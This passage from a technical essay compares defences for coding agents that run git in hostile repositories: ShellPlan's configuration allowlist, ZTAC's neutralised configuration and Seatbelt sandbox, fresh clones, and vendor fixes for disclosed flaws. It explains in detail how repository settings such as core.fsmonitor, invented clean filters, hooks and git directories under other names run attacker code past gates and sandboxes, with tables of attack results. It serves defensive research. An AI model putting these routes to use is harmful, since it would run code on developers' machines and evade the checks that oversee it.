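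| Replace or skip configuration files | `GIT_CONFIG_GLOBAL`, `GIT_CONFIG_SYSTEM`, `GIT_CONFIG_NOSYSTEM`, `HOME`, `XDG_CONFIG_HOME` |
| Add settings | `GIT_CONFIG_COUNT` with its numbered keys and values |
| Name a program | `GIT_EXTERNAL_DIFF`, `GIT_PAGER`, `GIT_EDITOR`, `GIT_SEQUENCE_EDITOR`, `GIT_SSH`, `GIT_SSH_COMMAND`, `GIT_ASKPASS` |
| Change where git finds its own programs | `GIT_EXEC_PATH` |
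| Write a log to a file | `GIT_TRACE`, `GIT_TRACE2` and their relatives |

Several of the program variables fall back to more general ones. For example, if `GIT_PAGER` is unset, git can use `PAGER`, which many other tools also read.

A gate that inspects configuration with `git config` can check the wrong file when `GIT_CONFIG` is set. The variable changes which file `git config` reads but has no effect on other git commands, so the gate checks one file and the `git status` that follows uses others.

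An attacker who can write only to the repository doesn't control these variables. The gate still has to read them, because a value the developer set for good reasons changes what git will do.

### The image library, resolved twice

Suppose the developer unpacked the library into `/home/dev/imagelib` and the agent proposes `git status` there. The user's own configuration contains only a name and an email address, and the system file is empty. The second column of the table shows the procedure with no git variables in the environment. The third shows it with only `GIT_DIR` set, pointing to the git directory of a fresh clone of the same project.

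| Stage | No git variables | `GIT_DIR=/home/dev/clone/.git` |
|---|---|---|
| Repository | `.git` in the current directory, found at once | the clone's git directory, with no search |
| Ownership check | passes, since the developer owns the files | git skips it |
| System and global scopes | a name and an email address | the same |
| Local scope | a monitor script and a clean command for the invented filter | neither |
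| Worktree and command scopes | empty | empty |
| `core.fsmonitor` | the attacker's script | no value |
| Filter on images | the attributes file assigns it and the configuration defines it | the attributes file assigns it, but nothing defines it |
| Verdict | escalate | allow |

The command and the files in the directory are the same in both cases. With `GIT_DIR` set, git takes the current directory as the working tree, so it still reads the library's attributes file, but the filter does nothing without a definition.

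The variable can also make a safe command dangerous. A developer may have set `GIT_DIR` to the unpacked library's git directory during earlier work and then moved to the clean clone. Running `git status` there starts the attacker's monitor, even though every file under the current directory is harmless. A gate that checked the disk but not the environment would approve the command.

### How ShellPlan asks git

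Li's gate, ShellPlan, leaves most of this procedure to git. Before starting any git command, it runs fixed queries: `git rev-parse`, which can report the directories git is using, and `git config --list --show-scope -z`, which lists every setting with its scope.

The second query's options matter because, according to Git's reference, a query for a single file or scope ignores includes by default, while a query across all sources follows them. A gate that queried only the local scope would miss any settings in included files. The `-z` option ends each entry with a null character instead of a line break, so an attacker can't make one value look like two entries by putting a line break in it.

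ShellPlan queries the workspace repository, the directories its pointers lead to, submodules, and every nested `.git` directory or pointer file below the top of the working tree. It starts the git command only if every pointer resolves and every key in the local and worktree scopes is on a list of permitted keys. The list excludes keys for hooks, filters, monitors, external diff programs, text converters and SSH commands.

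Such a list handles settings whose names the repository chooses. The filter in the image library fails the check whatever the attacker called it, because no filter command is on the list. ShellPlan also doesn't have to read the attributes file or predict whether git will hash an image on this run. But this approach is less precise than the full procedure. If a developer has defined a filter that no file uses, or moved the hooks directory for an innocent reason, ShellPlan escalates every `git status` in that repository.

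Li's replay of recorded agent sessions gives a loose upper limit on how many extra prompts come from judging configuration. ShellPlan escalated 221 of 564 read-only steps. Two constructs it doesn't support, the directory change `cd` and the line-numbering tool `nl`, account for 198 of these, so configuration caused at most 23. The sessions ran in prepared benchmark images, where unusual local settings are probably rare, so a developer with a customised repository should expect more prompts.

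Refusing `cd` also keeps the agent from moving into a nested repository between commands. Li suggests adding support for `cd` by tracking the working directory. A vendor that did so would have to check the configuration that applies in each new directory, or the failure in Copilot CLI could return.

### What the audits found

Li tested all 85 concrete keys on the list with nine git subcommands under `strace`, a Linux tool that records the system calls a program makes. In 765 runs, git never started a foreign program. This is good evidence that no permitted key is simply an executable setting that Li overlooked.

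The evidence has limits. The 765 runs equal 85 keys times 9 subcommands, so each pair of key and subcommand was run once. This leaves combinations of keys untested and allows little variation in values. The reported result is for git 2.43.0 and covers the programs that git started, but does not cover files written or connections opened.

Even a careful author can miss many faults, as two earlier rounds of line-by-line review showed. The first found 15 faults in ShellPlan, 8 of them security faults, including escapes through pointer files and hard links (second names for the same file). The second found 18, including 6 security faults, one of which let the agent write into the common directory of a linked worktree.

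Another fault from the second round needed no executable setting in the repository. Git LFS, an extension that keeps large files outside the normal history, usually registers its filter in the user's own configuration. A repository's attributes file can assign that filter to any path, and git then runs it. Li's final guarantee makes an explicit exception for helpers named in trusted configuration, and treats the environment, the user's settings and programs outside the workspace as trusted. That is a reasonable assumption about who wrote the filter, but it isn't quite enough under the effect policy, because a trusted filter may write files of its own or contact a server, and the repository's attributes file determines which files go through it.

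In a third round, on the frozen release, Li tried 43 new attacks. Of these, 21 had a forbidden effect when Bash ran them, and ShellPlan stopped all 21 under the policies that don't allow writing to the workspace. The round exposed one gap, in a mode that does allow writing. ShellPlan gets the settings from git, but it used its own test for what counts as a git directory. That test missed an arrangement with symbolic links that git accepts, so the agent could write to the configuration there. In a follow-up with 52 commands, Bash ran hooks in 20 cases and ShellPlan in none, because ShellPlan escalates the options that direct git to another directory and its configuration check blocked the rest.

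A check inside the gate also covers only the commands that pass through it. When Li connected ShellPlan to Codex, ShellPlan rejected the model's `git status` in a hostile repository, but Codex's own status query at startup had already run a filter from that repository.

### Asking git or imitating it

This still counts as static classification, because the gate decides before the proposed command starts, based on the state that the command will read. But it is no longer pure analysis, because the gate decides by running git queries in a repository that an attacker may have written. Git's manual advises against this, and the approach is sound only if the queries themselves are harmless.

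Li assumes that ShellPlan's queries write no files and start no programs, but GitHub's advisory lists `rev-parse` among the operations during which git may run a configured command. Both can be right, since `rev-parse` has many forms and ShellPlan uses fixed ones. Li also traced 23 runs of ShellPlan inside Codex and matched every program start to a logged command or to one of the queries. That is modest support for an assumption on which the whole check depends, so a vendor should trace the exact queries in repositories designed to attack them. According to the documentation, `git config --list` sends its output through a pager by default when it writes to a terminal. The repository's configuration can set which program runs as the pager, so the gate has to capture the output or turn the pager off.

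The alternative is to write the whole procedure anew, so that the gate only ever reads files. Nothing of the attacker's could then start during the check. But the rules have changed repeatedly, and the gate would have to match the version on each user's machine:

- The ownership check at first looked at one path. Git's developers later extended it to three.
- When they defined protected configuration, git still ignored `safe.directory` in the command scope. The form ending in `/*` is in the reference for 2.51.0, while an earlier copy of the code compares such a value literally and so grants no exception.
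- In Git's *[PATCH v8 5/5] setup.c*, which created the bare-repository setting, `explicit` refused every bare repository that git found by searching. Later code exempted paths ending in `.git`, and Git's *Merge branch 'jc/safe-implicit-bare'* extended the exemption to the git directories of worktrees and submodules.
- The first release with conditional includes compared the git directory's location only after resolving symbolic links. Later versions also try the unresolved path.

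If the gate predicts that git will accept a repository and git refuses it, the worst outcome is a needless prompt. The opposite error can break the policy. For example, a gate that followed the first version of the bare-repository rule might approve a command because it predicts that git will refuse the repository, while a newer git applies an exemption and reads the configuration. Matching git's behavior also requires tracking small details. One Rust library that opens repositories itself, with source published on docs.rs, records whether the caller named the git directory explicitly so that it can skip the bare-repository check where git would.

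Querying the installed git avoids these mismatches because the same program resolves the configuration both times. This works only if the gate runs the same executable in the same directory and environment, and the files don't change in between. Git outputs only keys and values, so the gate's author still has to know what each key does. A key added in a new version causes no harm, because ShellPlan escalates when a key isn't on the list. The remaining risk is that a listed key changes meaning. This has already happened once with `core.fsmonitor`, and a future version could let a harmless key name a program. The list would then admit an executable setting until someone repeated the 765 runs on the new version.

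## The case for running git with its configuration neutralised

ShellPlan can evaluate a repository's settings only if somebody has worked out what each key does in the installed version of git. A caller can instead override the settings without reading them, by starting git with the same environment and options every time.

Neutralising any one key is much simpler than classification. Values from the command line override every file, so an attacker's `core.fsmonitor` has no effect whether it is in the main configuration file, the second file for worktrees or a file that one of them includes. The caller doesn't have to find the value or run queries in a directory that an attacker may have written. Overriding the value also avoids ShellPlan's needless prompts in a repository with an unusual but harmless setting.

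### The layers in ZTAC

Commey's prototype, Zero-Trust Agent Cells (ZTAC), is a worked example. Its agent can't start programs, so it sends a request to a *broker*, a separate trusted program that chooses git's inputs and starts it in a sandbox. The table lists what Commey does to those inputs. Where the paper doesn't say how, the second column gives a method from Git's manual.

| Layer | Means | What it closes |
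|---|---|---|
| Cleared environment | the broker passes on only variables it has set itself | inherited variables that name programs, redirect git or write logs, and any passwords or keys among them |
| No system or global configuration | `GIT_CONFIG_SYSTEM` and `GIT_CONFIG_GLOBAL` set to `/dev/null` | the user's own filters, aliases and conditional includes, which a repository could otherwise bring into play |
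| Fixed repository location | `GIT_DIR` and `GIT_WORK_TREE` | nested bare repositories that git would find by searching |
| 14 pinned settings | command-line configuration | hooks, the file monitor, the pager, the editor, the credential helper, the SSH command and every protocol except local files |
| Options for `diff`, `show` and `log` | `--no-ext-diff` and `--no-textconv` | external comparison programs and text converters |

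A caller can turn off hooks by setting `core.hooksPath` to `/dev/null`. Because `/dev/null` isn't a directory, git finds no hooks there. The protocol restriction stops git from fetching or pushing over the network, so the agent has to use the broker's own web tool instead.

The two options in the last row turn off a feature instead of replacing the value of one key, as a pinned setting does. They therefore work against a diff driver or text converter whatever the attacker named it.

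The layers also depend on one another. ZTAC sets `HOME`, the variable programs use to find the user's personal files, to the agent's workspace. On its own, this change would make git less safe, because git would look for the user's global `.gitconfig` among the project's files, where an attacker could have left one. Git would treat that file as protected configuration and apply even the settings that it ignores in a repository's own configuration. ZTAC prevents this by disabling global configuration.

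The caller still has to check arguments when configuration is neutralised, because an agent could use its own `-c` to restore a setting that the broker has overridden. ZTAC requires the first word after `git` to be a subcommand, which excludes `-c` and `-C`. It also refuses options that write files, run programs or select another repository. Because git accepts abbreviated long options, ZTAC refuses any argument whose name is a prefix of a refused option. This part of ZTAC is a blocklist like those Chen and Lin studied, and Commey relies on the sandbox to handle options the blocklist misses.

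### Overrides that misfire

According to Git's manual, `-c <key>=` sets the key to an empty string, which git reads as "false" where it expects a boolean. An empty value works as an override for `core.fsmonitor` in both old and new versions of git. The word "false" works only in newer versions, because older ones treat it as the path of a program, as they do with "true".

Setting a git configuration key to an empty string doesn't always disable it. Commey first did this with `diff.external`, the key for a program that replaces git's built-in comparison, and git tried to run a command with no name for every textual diff. The tests missed this at first because they used only `git diff --stat`, which prints a count of changed lines for each file. ZTAC now passes `--no-ext-diff` instead, and its tests include a plain `git diff`. The mistake created no security hole, but it broke one of the commands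 that agents use most. To catch such mistakes, a vendor would have to test every permitted subcommand with the complete set of overrides, and repeat the tests for each new version of git.

Other overrides fail because a more specific key takes precedence over them. `core.pager` sets the paging program for all commands, but `pager.<command>` can set a different one for a single command. The option `--no-pager` turns off paging in both cases. Similarly, `protocol.allow` is only a default, which a repository can override for individual protocols. According to git's manual, the environment variable `GIT_ALLOW_PROTOCOL` permits only the protocols it lists and overrides any existing configuration.

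Git uses the first matching `core.gitProxy` entry. Command-line values are read last, so a matching entry in the repository's configuration takes precedence. Forbidding the `git://` protocol therefore works better than trying to override the proxy.

These settings all have fixed names, so a caller can in principle handle them all. In practice, it has to know how git combines the values of each one, which requires some of the same detailed knowledge that a classifier needs. But the caller needs that knowledge only for a few dozen dangerous keys.

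### What the user loses

Disabling the user's configuration prevents two behaviours that are awkward for a classifier to handle. A hostile attributes file can no longer send files through the user's Git LFS filter, and a repository can no longer activate the developer's work settings through its choice of remote URL.

Neutralising the configuration can also make git report wrong results. A project that uses Git LFS stores a short text in the history in place of each large file, and a filter translates between the two. Without the filter's definition, git hashes the large file itself, gets a hash that doesn't match the stored one, and reports the file as modified. On Windows, the system configuration often sets git to convert line endings, and without that setting, untouched text files can appear as modified. Git prints no error in either case, so the agent may act on a false list of changes.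 A caller can restore the line-ending setting with `-c` without letting git run another program, but restoring the LFS filter requires allowing one to run.

Neutralising the configuration also removes the user's `safe.directory` and `safe.bareRepository` entries. Without the `safe.directory` entries, git refuses repositories that the user had exempted from the ownership check, which is only a nuisance. Losing `safe.bareRepository=explicit` is worse, because git goes back to accepting nested bare repositories. Neither loss matters in ZTAC, because git skips both checks when the caller names the git directory.

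A caller that lets git search for the repository has to supply the `safe.directory` entries again. It can pass them with `-c`, but some older versions of git ignore them there. Pointing `GIT_CONFIG_GLOBAL` at the caller's own file, containing only the entries it wants, is more dependable.

Running git under another user account is a common way to limit what it can access, but it fails Git's ownership check because the files still belong to the developer. The caller then has to exempt the directory or specify it through `GIT_DIR`. Either step bypasses a safety check, though a repository unpacked from an archive would have passed it anyway.

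### The trap that remains

Suppose the agent working on the image library asks ZTAC's broker to run `git status`. The subcommand is on the permitted list, and the request includes no options to refuse. The broker starts git with a cleared environment and fixes its git directory to the library's.

Git reads both of the attacker's entries from the local configuration: the monitor script under `core.fsmonitor` and the clean command for the invented filter. The broker's value for `core.fsmonitor` overrides the attacker's, so git refreshes the index without running the script.

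A test outside Commey's paper supports this step. *A Git Config Key Ran Code in Seven Coding Agents*, published on 9 September 2026 by grith, a company that sells a security layer for agents, reports running `git status` three ways in a directory that came with a hostile `core.fsmonitor` setting. The monitor command ran with git's defaults and with `safe.bareRepository` set to `explicit`, which much of the commentary recommends, but not when the caller overrode `core.fsmonitor` with an empty value. For an unpacked archive, this is more direct evidence than Commey's own monitor attack, in which the agent must first write the setting into the configuration during the session, which ZTAC's file rules forbid.

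Git then has to hash the images, which the attributes file assigns to the invented filter. No pinned setting covers that filter, and `git status` has no equivalent of `--no-textconv` for filters, so git tries to start the attacker's program.

Commey's test without the sandbox exposed this limit, although the trigger there was `git add`. He relies on the sandbox to cover this route, and without it the other layers would do little to contain the damage. The filter would inherit no passwords from the environment, but it would run under the developer's account, so it could still open the developer's private key by its full path even with `HOME` changed.

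The problem was known well before coding agents were common. Justin Steven's 2022 advisory, *Git honours embedded bare repos, and exploitation via core.fsmonitor*, mentions a flaw that another researcher had published that February. A repository with a malicious filter configuration could run code in the graphical git client GitHub Desktop before version 2.9.4, after some user interaction.

The caller could fix this by first listing the repository's settings and overriding every filter name with an empty value. This would stop the filter in the image library, but it reintroduces the work that neutralisation was supposed to avoid. The caller again has to query a hostile repository and find every file that contributes settings, and nothing must change between the query and the run.

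The pinned settings also have a weakness that ShellPlan's list of permitted keys doesn't, because they are a blocklist. If a new version of git adds a key that names a program, git runs that program until somebody adds the key to the fourteen pinned settings. Without a sandbox, filters already make neutralisation unsound against a hostile repository, and each release of git may add another gap.

### Can git ignore local configuration?

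The filter would be harmless if git didn't read the repository's own settings. But the version of Git's manual that came with King's commit on untrusted git directories lists variables for skipping the system and global configuration files, and none for skipping the local one.

A switch that made git ignore all local configuration would be hard to provide, because git needs some local settings to read the repository. `core.repositoryFormatVersion` gives the version of the storage format, and the keys under `extensions` record departures from the default. For example, `extensions.objectFormat` specifies which hash function identifies the stored objects. If git ignored that key in a repository that uses SHA-256 instead of the older SHA-1, it would misread the whole history.

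Other local settings affect whether git's output is correct. For example, `core.fileMode` records whether the filesystem reliably tracks which files are executable. If this is set to `false` and git ignores the setting, `git status` can report files as changed when their contents are identical.

Two other local keys, `core.worktree` and `core.bare`, specify where the working tree is and whether there is one, but a caller can set both from outside the configuration. Git needs only a few other settings, and none of them specifies a program to run. Git can read the history of an ordinary repository in the default format without any configuration file.

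Nearly all the configuration an attacker can exploit is optional, but git has no way to load only the necessary part. A caller can get the same result by giving git a different git directory, with a configuration file that the attacker didn't write.

### Working from a fresh clone

The simplest way to get such a directory is to clone the untrusted one, as Git's developers recommend. The clone has new configuration, which doesn't define the invented filter, and none of the attacker's hooks. It also omits the attributes file inside the original git directory, the original index and any worktree-specific settings.

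A clone also lasts, unlike command-line overrides. Overrides protect a single run of git, and the hostile configuration stays on the disk. If the developer later opens the unpacked library in an editor that calls git, or types `git status` in a terminal, the monitor script runs with nothing to stop it. If the developer keeps the clone and deletes the original directory, those later programs are safe from it too. (A nested bare repository among the tracked files would survive the cloning, so git still needs `safe.bareRepository` set to `explicit`.)

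Cloning runs `upload-pack` on the untrusted directory, so the safest arrangement, according to Git's manual, is to serve the original repository from an unprivileged user account, for instance through git's own server program or SSH. The developer's account then only receives the data, and an attacker who exploited a flaw in `upload-pack` would control only an account with access to very little.

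The drawback is that a clone contains only committed work. Suppose the sender of the image library had started fixing the bug and left changes in two files, one of them staged. `git status` lists both files in the unpacked directory but reports no changes in the clone, so the agent starts from the last commit without knowing that a half-finished fix exists. The clone also lacks untracked files and any changes the sender had put aside with `git stash`.

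This rules out making a new clone for every `git status`, since git would report each one as clean. It's less of a problem if the developer clones once, before the session begins, and the agent works in that clone throughout. Git then reports everything the agent changes, and only the work that was uncommitted when the clone was made is missing.

A caller can recover much of that work too by setting `GIT_DIR` to the clone's git directory and `GIT_WORK_TREE` to the unpacked library, much as in the second resolution of the library in the previous section. Git then takes its settings from the clone and compares the clone's index with the files the sender supplied. `git status` lists both edited files and any untracked ones. It no longer shows that one of the edited files was staged, because that information was in the original index.

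To restore that as well, the caller could copy the original index and set `GIT_INDEX_FILE` to the copy's path. Content the sender staged but never committed isn't in the clone, so `git diff` would also need to read the original object store. According to git's manual, `GIT_ALTERNATE_OBJECT_DIRECTORIES` adds object stores that git reads but doesn't write to.

Commey and Li test neither arrangement. By the documented rules, both remove the attacker's filter definition while keeping most of what `git status` is for. But git still has to parse an index and objects that an attacker may have crafted to exploit a bug in git. Submodules have their own git directories, so the caller must also replace those or tell git to skip the submodules. Every new commit in the original repository would also make the copy out of date. The work seems worthwhile for an archive that arrives once, but it would be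 hard to keep up for a repository in which the developer and the agent both commit all day.

### GitSpawn and the fixes

Coding agents also run git themselves in the background to check the current branch or find changed files. These calls don't go through the command gate, so nobody approves them and no classifier in the gate checks them. A vendor can still neutralise their configuration by routing every git call through one shared function that adds the overrides.

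On 1 September 2026, Francisco Rosales of Manifold Security published GitSpawn, a set of eight findings in seven agents. All eight used `core.fsmonitor`, and each let an attacker run code under the developer's account if they could deliver a directory with its git directory inside. Cloning, fetching or pulling from a hostile server wasn't enough. According to OpenAI's Codex advisory, as quoted by grith, the helper ran outside the command sandbox and without an approval prompt.

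grith's account of 9 September gives the following status for seven of the eight findings:

| Agent | Reported | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, first finding | 26 June 2026 | fixed in 2.1.196 |
| Codex CLI | not given | versions 0.102.0 to 0.130.0 affected, fixed in 0.131.0 (CVE-2026-19592) |
| Goose | 13 July 2026 | fixed in 1.44.0 (CVE-2026-72718) |
| Qwen Code | 7 July 2026 | accepted by the vendor, not fixed in 0.22.3 |
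| Grok Build | 14 July 2026 | closed as a duplicate, not fixed in 1.0.13 |
| Claude Code, second finding | 15 July 2026 | closed as a duplicate, not fixed in 2.1.252 |
| Hermes | 20 July 2026 | no response to the report, not fixed in 0.21.0 (CVE-2026-71963) |

The seventh agent is apparently Cursor, which Rosales names in his title but grith leaves out of the table. OpenAI also published advisories for the desktop version of Codex on macOS and Windows.

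The vendors seem to have chosen different fixes. grith searched the program files of Claude Code 2.1.263, 2.1.265 and 2.1.266 and found the text of three overrides: an empty `core.fsmonitor`, `core.hooksPath` set to `/dev/null`, and `safe.bareRepository` set to `explicit`. It concludes that Anthropic now neutralises these settings on every git call, and that the gap behind the second finding closed after 2.1.252. That may well be right, but the text alone doesn't show which calls use the overrides. Tracing the program as it runs in a hostile repository would settle this.

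In Codex 0.153.4, grith found neither the monitor override nor the bare-repository setting. OpenAI had already fixed the reported path, so grith rightly doesn't conclude that Codex was unprotected.

Even if Claude Code applies the three overrides everywhere, they cover only hooks, the file monitor and nested bare repositories, not filters. grith calls its two settings the correct ones, which is true for the two delivery routes it tested, but it didn't test a filter. Anthropic may have other measures against filters.

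The startup query that Li caught running a repository's filter provides such a test for Codex. Li saw this in version 0.171.0, released well after the GitSpawn fix, with the sandbox in read-only mode. The call already included options meant to disable hooks, but git still ran a shell command from the filter, outside the sandbox. Li reported this to OpenAI on 22 November 2026 and is withholding the details until a fix is available.

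Li stopped the filter by giving the startup call an isolated git directory, so that git no longer took its settings from the repository.

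## The case for confining whatever git runs

Li could isolate Codex's startup call only after discovering that the call existed and that a filter could run in it. A sandbox doesn't depend on that discovery. Git may read the attacker's configuration and try to start the attacker's program, but any program has to open files and make connections through the operating system's kernel, which blocks anything outside the limits the caller set beforehand.

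The kernel checks what a program tries to do, so nobody has to know why git started it. The same limits apply to file monitors, filters, hooks, programs started by settings that git's developers add later, and git itself. If an attacker crafts an index file to exploit a bug in git, no executable setting is involved, so neither ShellPlan's list of permitted keys nor ZTAC's pinned settings would help. The sandbox would still limit what the hijacked git process can do.

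A vendor can also build a sandbox largely from software that attackers have tested for years. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, a 2026 post about the company's own agents, reports that standard isolation tools have been dependable. The most consequential incident in the post came through a network proxy that Anthropic had written itself. A classifier that imitates git is also custom software. One company's experience is limited evidence, but it is consistent with the 33 faults that Li's first two reviews found in ShellPlan.

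Sandboxing also reduces prompts. According to the post, Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention as they saw more of them. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), which announced Claude Code's sandbox, reports that sandboxing cut prompts by 84% in the company's own use.

### What each limit does to the filter

macOS has a kernel facility named Seatbelt. The caller writes a *profile*, a list of clauses that allow or deny operations such as reading a file, opening a connection or starting a program, and then starts git under it. The same profile applies to every program that git starts. Seatbelt follows symbolic links before it compares a path with the profile, so a link with a harmless name doesn't help an attacker. Apple has marked the interface as deprecated, but Commey notes that agent sandboxes on macOS still use it.

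On Linux, Codex combines Bubblewrap and Landlock. Bubblewrap starts a program with its own view of the disk, in which the caller can make a directory read-only or leave it out. It can also give the program a separate network with no outside connection. Landlock is a kernel feature that lets a process give up access to everything except certain directory trees. The process can't regain that access, and the programs it starts inherit the restriction.

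In the image library, the pinned settings have dealt with the monitor script, so only the clean filter for images remains to be dealt with. The effect policy sets three limits on that filter. A sandbox can add a fourth by preventing git from starting the filter.

| Limit | Without the limit | With the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Write only the index and its lock file | the filter can change source files or a shell's start-up file | its writes fail |
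| Read only the repository, git's installation and the user's git settings | it can read the developer's private SSH key | it can't open the key |
| No network | it can send out what it has read, or download more code | it can't connect to anything |
| Start only git's own programs | it runs | git can't start it |

With only the first three limits, the filter still runs and determines the content that git hashes, so it can make `git status` report an altered image as unchanged. That doesn't violate the effect policy, but the agent then works from a false report.

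With the fourth limit, the filter never starts. According to Git's page on attributes, when a filter fails, git uses the file's content unchanged, but the command fails if the configuration marks the filter as required. The attacker can therefore still stop `git status` from working by marking the filter as required, which is a nuisance but does no damage.

The file and network limits depend on each other. Anthropic points out that an agent without network isolation could send out the user's SSH keys, and one without file isolation could escape the sandbox and regain network access. It might, for example, change a file that an unconfined program runs later.

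### ZTAC's profile for git

Commey's broker generates a separate Seatbelt profile for each program it starts, and each profile denies everything by default. Git's profile allows it to read the system's libraries, the workspace and its *toolchain* (the directory that holds git's own programs), and to write to the workspace and a private temporary directory. Git has no network access and can execute only programs in its toolchain.

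The toolchain contains neither the attacker's filter nor the system's shell, through which git starts many such commands. The kernel therefore blocks the filter whatever the attacker named it, which closes the gap left by the pinned settings. If the toolchain also contained an interpreter, an attacker could name it as the filter and pass it code as an argument. Commey's profiles guard against this by forbidding programs to create processes. The ban also prevents anything from continuing to run in the background after a request ends.

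Hard links give a file more than one name, and a sandbox path rule that protects one name doesn't apply to the others. Commey's broker won't start any program while a file in the workspace has more than one name. This also blocks harmless repositories, because git may use hard links to save space when it clones from a local path.

ZTAC's profile allows more writing than the effect policy does. Git has to update its own records when it stages or commits, so the profile lets it write inside the git directory. The kernel therefore also permits the attack in which `git show` overwrote a repository's configuration, and ZTAC relies on its check of git's options to stop it. A vendor could write a stricter profile for `status`, `diff` and `log` that forbids all writing, and pass `--no-optional-locks` so that `status` doesn't try to save the index.

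### Why Linux is harder

Commey has built ZTAC only for macOS. He expects the sandbox around the agent itself to carry over to Linux, using Landlock, a separate network and seccomp, a kernel filter for system calls. The profiles for git and other programs are harder to port. On macOS, a Seatbelt profile can allow writing to the workspace but deny it for every file that matches a pattern, including files that don't exist yet. Landlock grants access to whole directory trees and can't make exceptions inside them. Commey suggests giving programs a view of the workspace that omits the protected files, or adding a supervisor that decides while the program runs.

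According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's sandbox stops a command on Linux from creating a protected file by putting an empty read-only file where the file would go while the command runs. If something kills the session before the sandbox can clean up, the empty file stays behind and can stop Claude Code from saving its settings.

Setting up the sandbox can also fail. Ubuntu 24.04 and later versions restrict a kernel feature that bubblewrap needs, so an administrator may have to grant it an exception. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. Even when the user has turned it on, Claude Code runs commands unconfined if the sandbox can't start, unless another setting makes it exit. Native Windows has no such sandbox. A vendor that approves git commands because a sandbox will confine them has to check that the sandbox is running.

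### Two results that seem to conflict

Li tested Codex's read-only sandbox without any approval rules. The tests included the 55 commands that misuse permitted tools and another 28 that try to change files in the workspace, 8 of them in the git directory. None of these 83 commands left a lasting change to a file, although Codex's checker had let most of the 55 through.

Commey's comparison looks much worse for sandboxes. He ran 74 scripted attacks against five configurations. The first gives the agent direct access to its tools, and the second adds an allowlist. The third puts a common kind of sandbox around every program the agent starts. Programs in this sandbox can read anything and start any program, but they can write only to the workspace and a temporary directory, and they can't use the network. The last two configurations are ZTAC without and with the sandbox around the agent's own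 process. The table shows how many attacks succeeded.

| Type of attack | Attempts | No defence | Allowlist | Allowlist and common sandbox | ZTAC, agent unconfined | Full ZTAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File access | 15 | 15 | 11 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Running programs | 21 | 21 | 18 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Files for later programs | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Network | 9 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Forged or replayed requests | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
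| Misused approvals | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent process bypassing the broker | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 74 | 74 | 66 | 56 | 12 | 2 |

(Full ZTAC also held 14 attacks for a reviewer, who in these tests never approved them.)

The two results are compatible because the sandboxes have different profiles. Codex's read-only mode doesn't let a command write anything that lasts, while Commey's common sandbox lets it write throughout the workspace. Li also ran the 28 workspace commands in Codex's more permissive mode, which allows workspace writes. All 20 commands aimed at ordinary files succeeded, and the 8 aimed at the git directory failed.

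Li and Commey also apply different policies. Li counts only lasting changes to files and excludes reading secrets from the threat model. Commey also counts stolen secrets, forged approvals and connections to forbidden servers.

Li and Commey also tested different targets. Li tested a sandbox around single commands. In Commey's comparison, 29 of the 56 successful attacks (the last four categories in the table) went through the agent's web tool, its request and approval system, or its own process. The common sandbox covers none of these, so those attacks are weak evidence of how well it confines git.

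In Commey's results for individual attacks, adding the common sandbox to the allowlist stopped ten attacks that the allowlist alone did not. In five of those ten, git starts a program because of the repository's files, through a file monitor, a hook, a nested bare repository, a filter or a rewritten configuration. This is good evidence for confinement, although Commey counts such an attack as stopped if the program can't leave a mark outside the workspace. The program may still run and change files inside the workspace, which would break the effect policy.

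Commey also rebuilt the mechanisms of ten publicly disclosed incidents. All ten succeeded against the allowlist alone.

| Incident | Agents | Common sandbox | Full ZTAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options of read-only commands that write files or run code | Claude Code | stopped | stopped |
| `git show` overwriting the repository's configuration | Codex | succeeded | stopped |
| File monitor in a nested bare repository | Copilot CLI | stopped | held for review |
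| GitSpawn | seven agents | stopped | stopped |
| Git directory under another name | Cursor | succeeded | stopped |
| Replaced interpreter in a Python environment | Cursor | succeeded | stopped |
| Editor task that runs when a folder opens | Antigravity | succeeded | held for review |
| Hook in an agent's project settings | Cursor | succeeded | held for review |
| Connection to a privileged local service | Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI | stopped | stopped |
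| Writing through a symbolic link in the project | six assistants | succeeded | stopped |

Commey wrote both the attacks and the defence and tested them on one small Python project, so his results likely overstate how well ZTAC works. His common sandbox only approximates what vendors ship and lacks some protections that Claude Code's documentation describes.

### Files that do harm later

The common sandbox stopped none of the eight attacks that leave a file for a later program. After the agent's session ended, Commey acted as the developer and ran `git status` in the planted repository or started the planted interpreter, both outside any sandbox. For editor tasks and agent hooks, he instead checked that the file the later program would read contained the attacker's command. According to Commey, most of the seven sandbox escapes that Pillar Security described in July 2026 also worked this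 way and left the sandbox intact.

This objection is serious for builds and tests, which have to write files, but much weaker for `git status`, `git diff` and `git log`, which can work without writing anything. In a read-only sandbox, a filter or a hijacked git process cannot leave a file behind.

But git runs alongside other tools. Five of the eight attacks used the agent's file-editing tool, which the common sandbox doesn't cover, and the other three used a Python script inside the sandbox. ZTAC applies the same path rules to the editing tool and to scripts. The rules cover files that other programs execute or read as configuration, such as editor tasks, agent settings and attributes files. ZTAC held the five edits for review and blocked the three scripts.

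Commey admits that these rules list only the programs he knows about. If another tool runs another kind of file, the rules don't cover it until somebody adds an entry. No rule can handle a build script or test that the agent has good reason to edit, because the developer will run it at the next build, and only somebody who reads the change can judge it.

Like the command-line overrides, a sandbox leaves the files that arrived with the repository in place, so the image library's monitor script is still a danger to any editor that runs git outside the sandbox.

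### Git directories under other names

A command that can write to a git directory's configuration or hooks can determine what the next unconfined git command runs. Vendors therefore protect these files even in sandboxes that allow writing to the rest of the workspace. Li's tests suggest that Codex makes the whole `.git` directory read-only in such sandboxes.

Anthropic's documentation describes a narrower rule for Claude Code. Sandboxed commands can't write to `hooks` or `config` inside `.git`, but git can still update the rest. When the agent works in a linked worktree, git may also write to the main repository's git directory, with the same two exceptions. As documented, this rule would have stopped the `git show` attack, which Commey's common sandbox did not stop. To protect all of git's settings, it would also have to cover the second configuration file for worktrees, the git directories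 of submodules, and any git directory that a pointer file leads to.

Git recognises a repository by its contents, so a rule that checks only for the name `.git` can miss one. In one of Commey's attacks, a Python script creates a git directory under another name in the workspace and sets a file monitor in its configuration. The developer later runs `git status` there. The common sandbox allows this because the script writes only ordinary files where it has write access.

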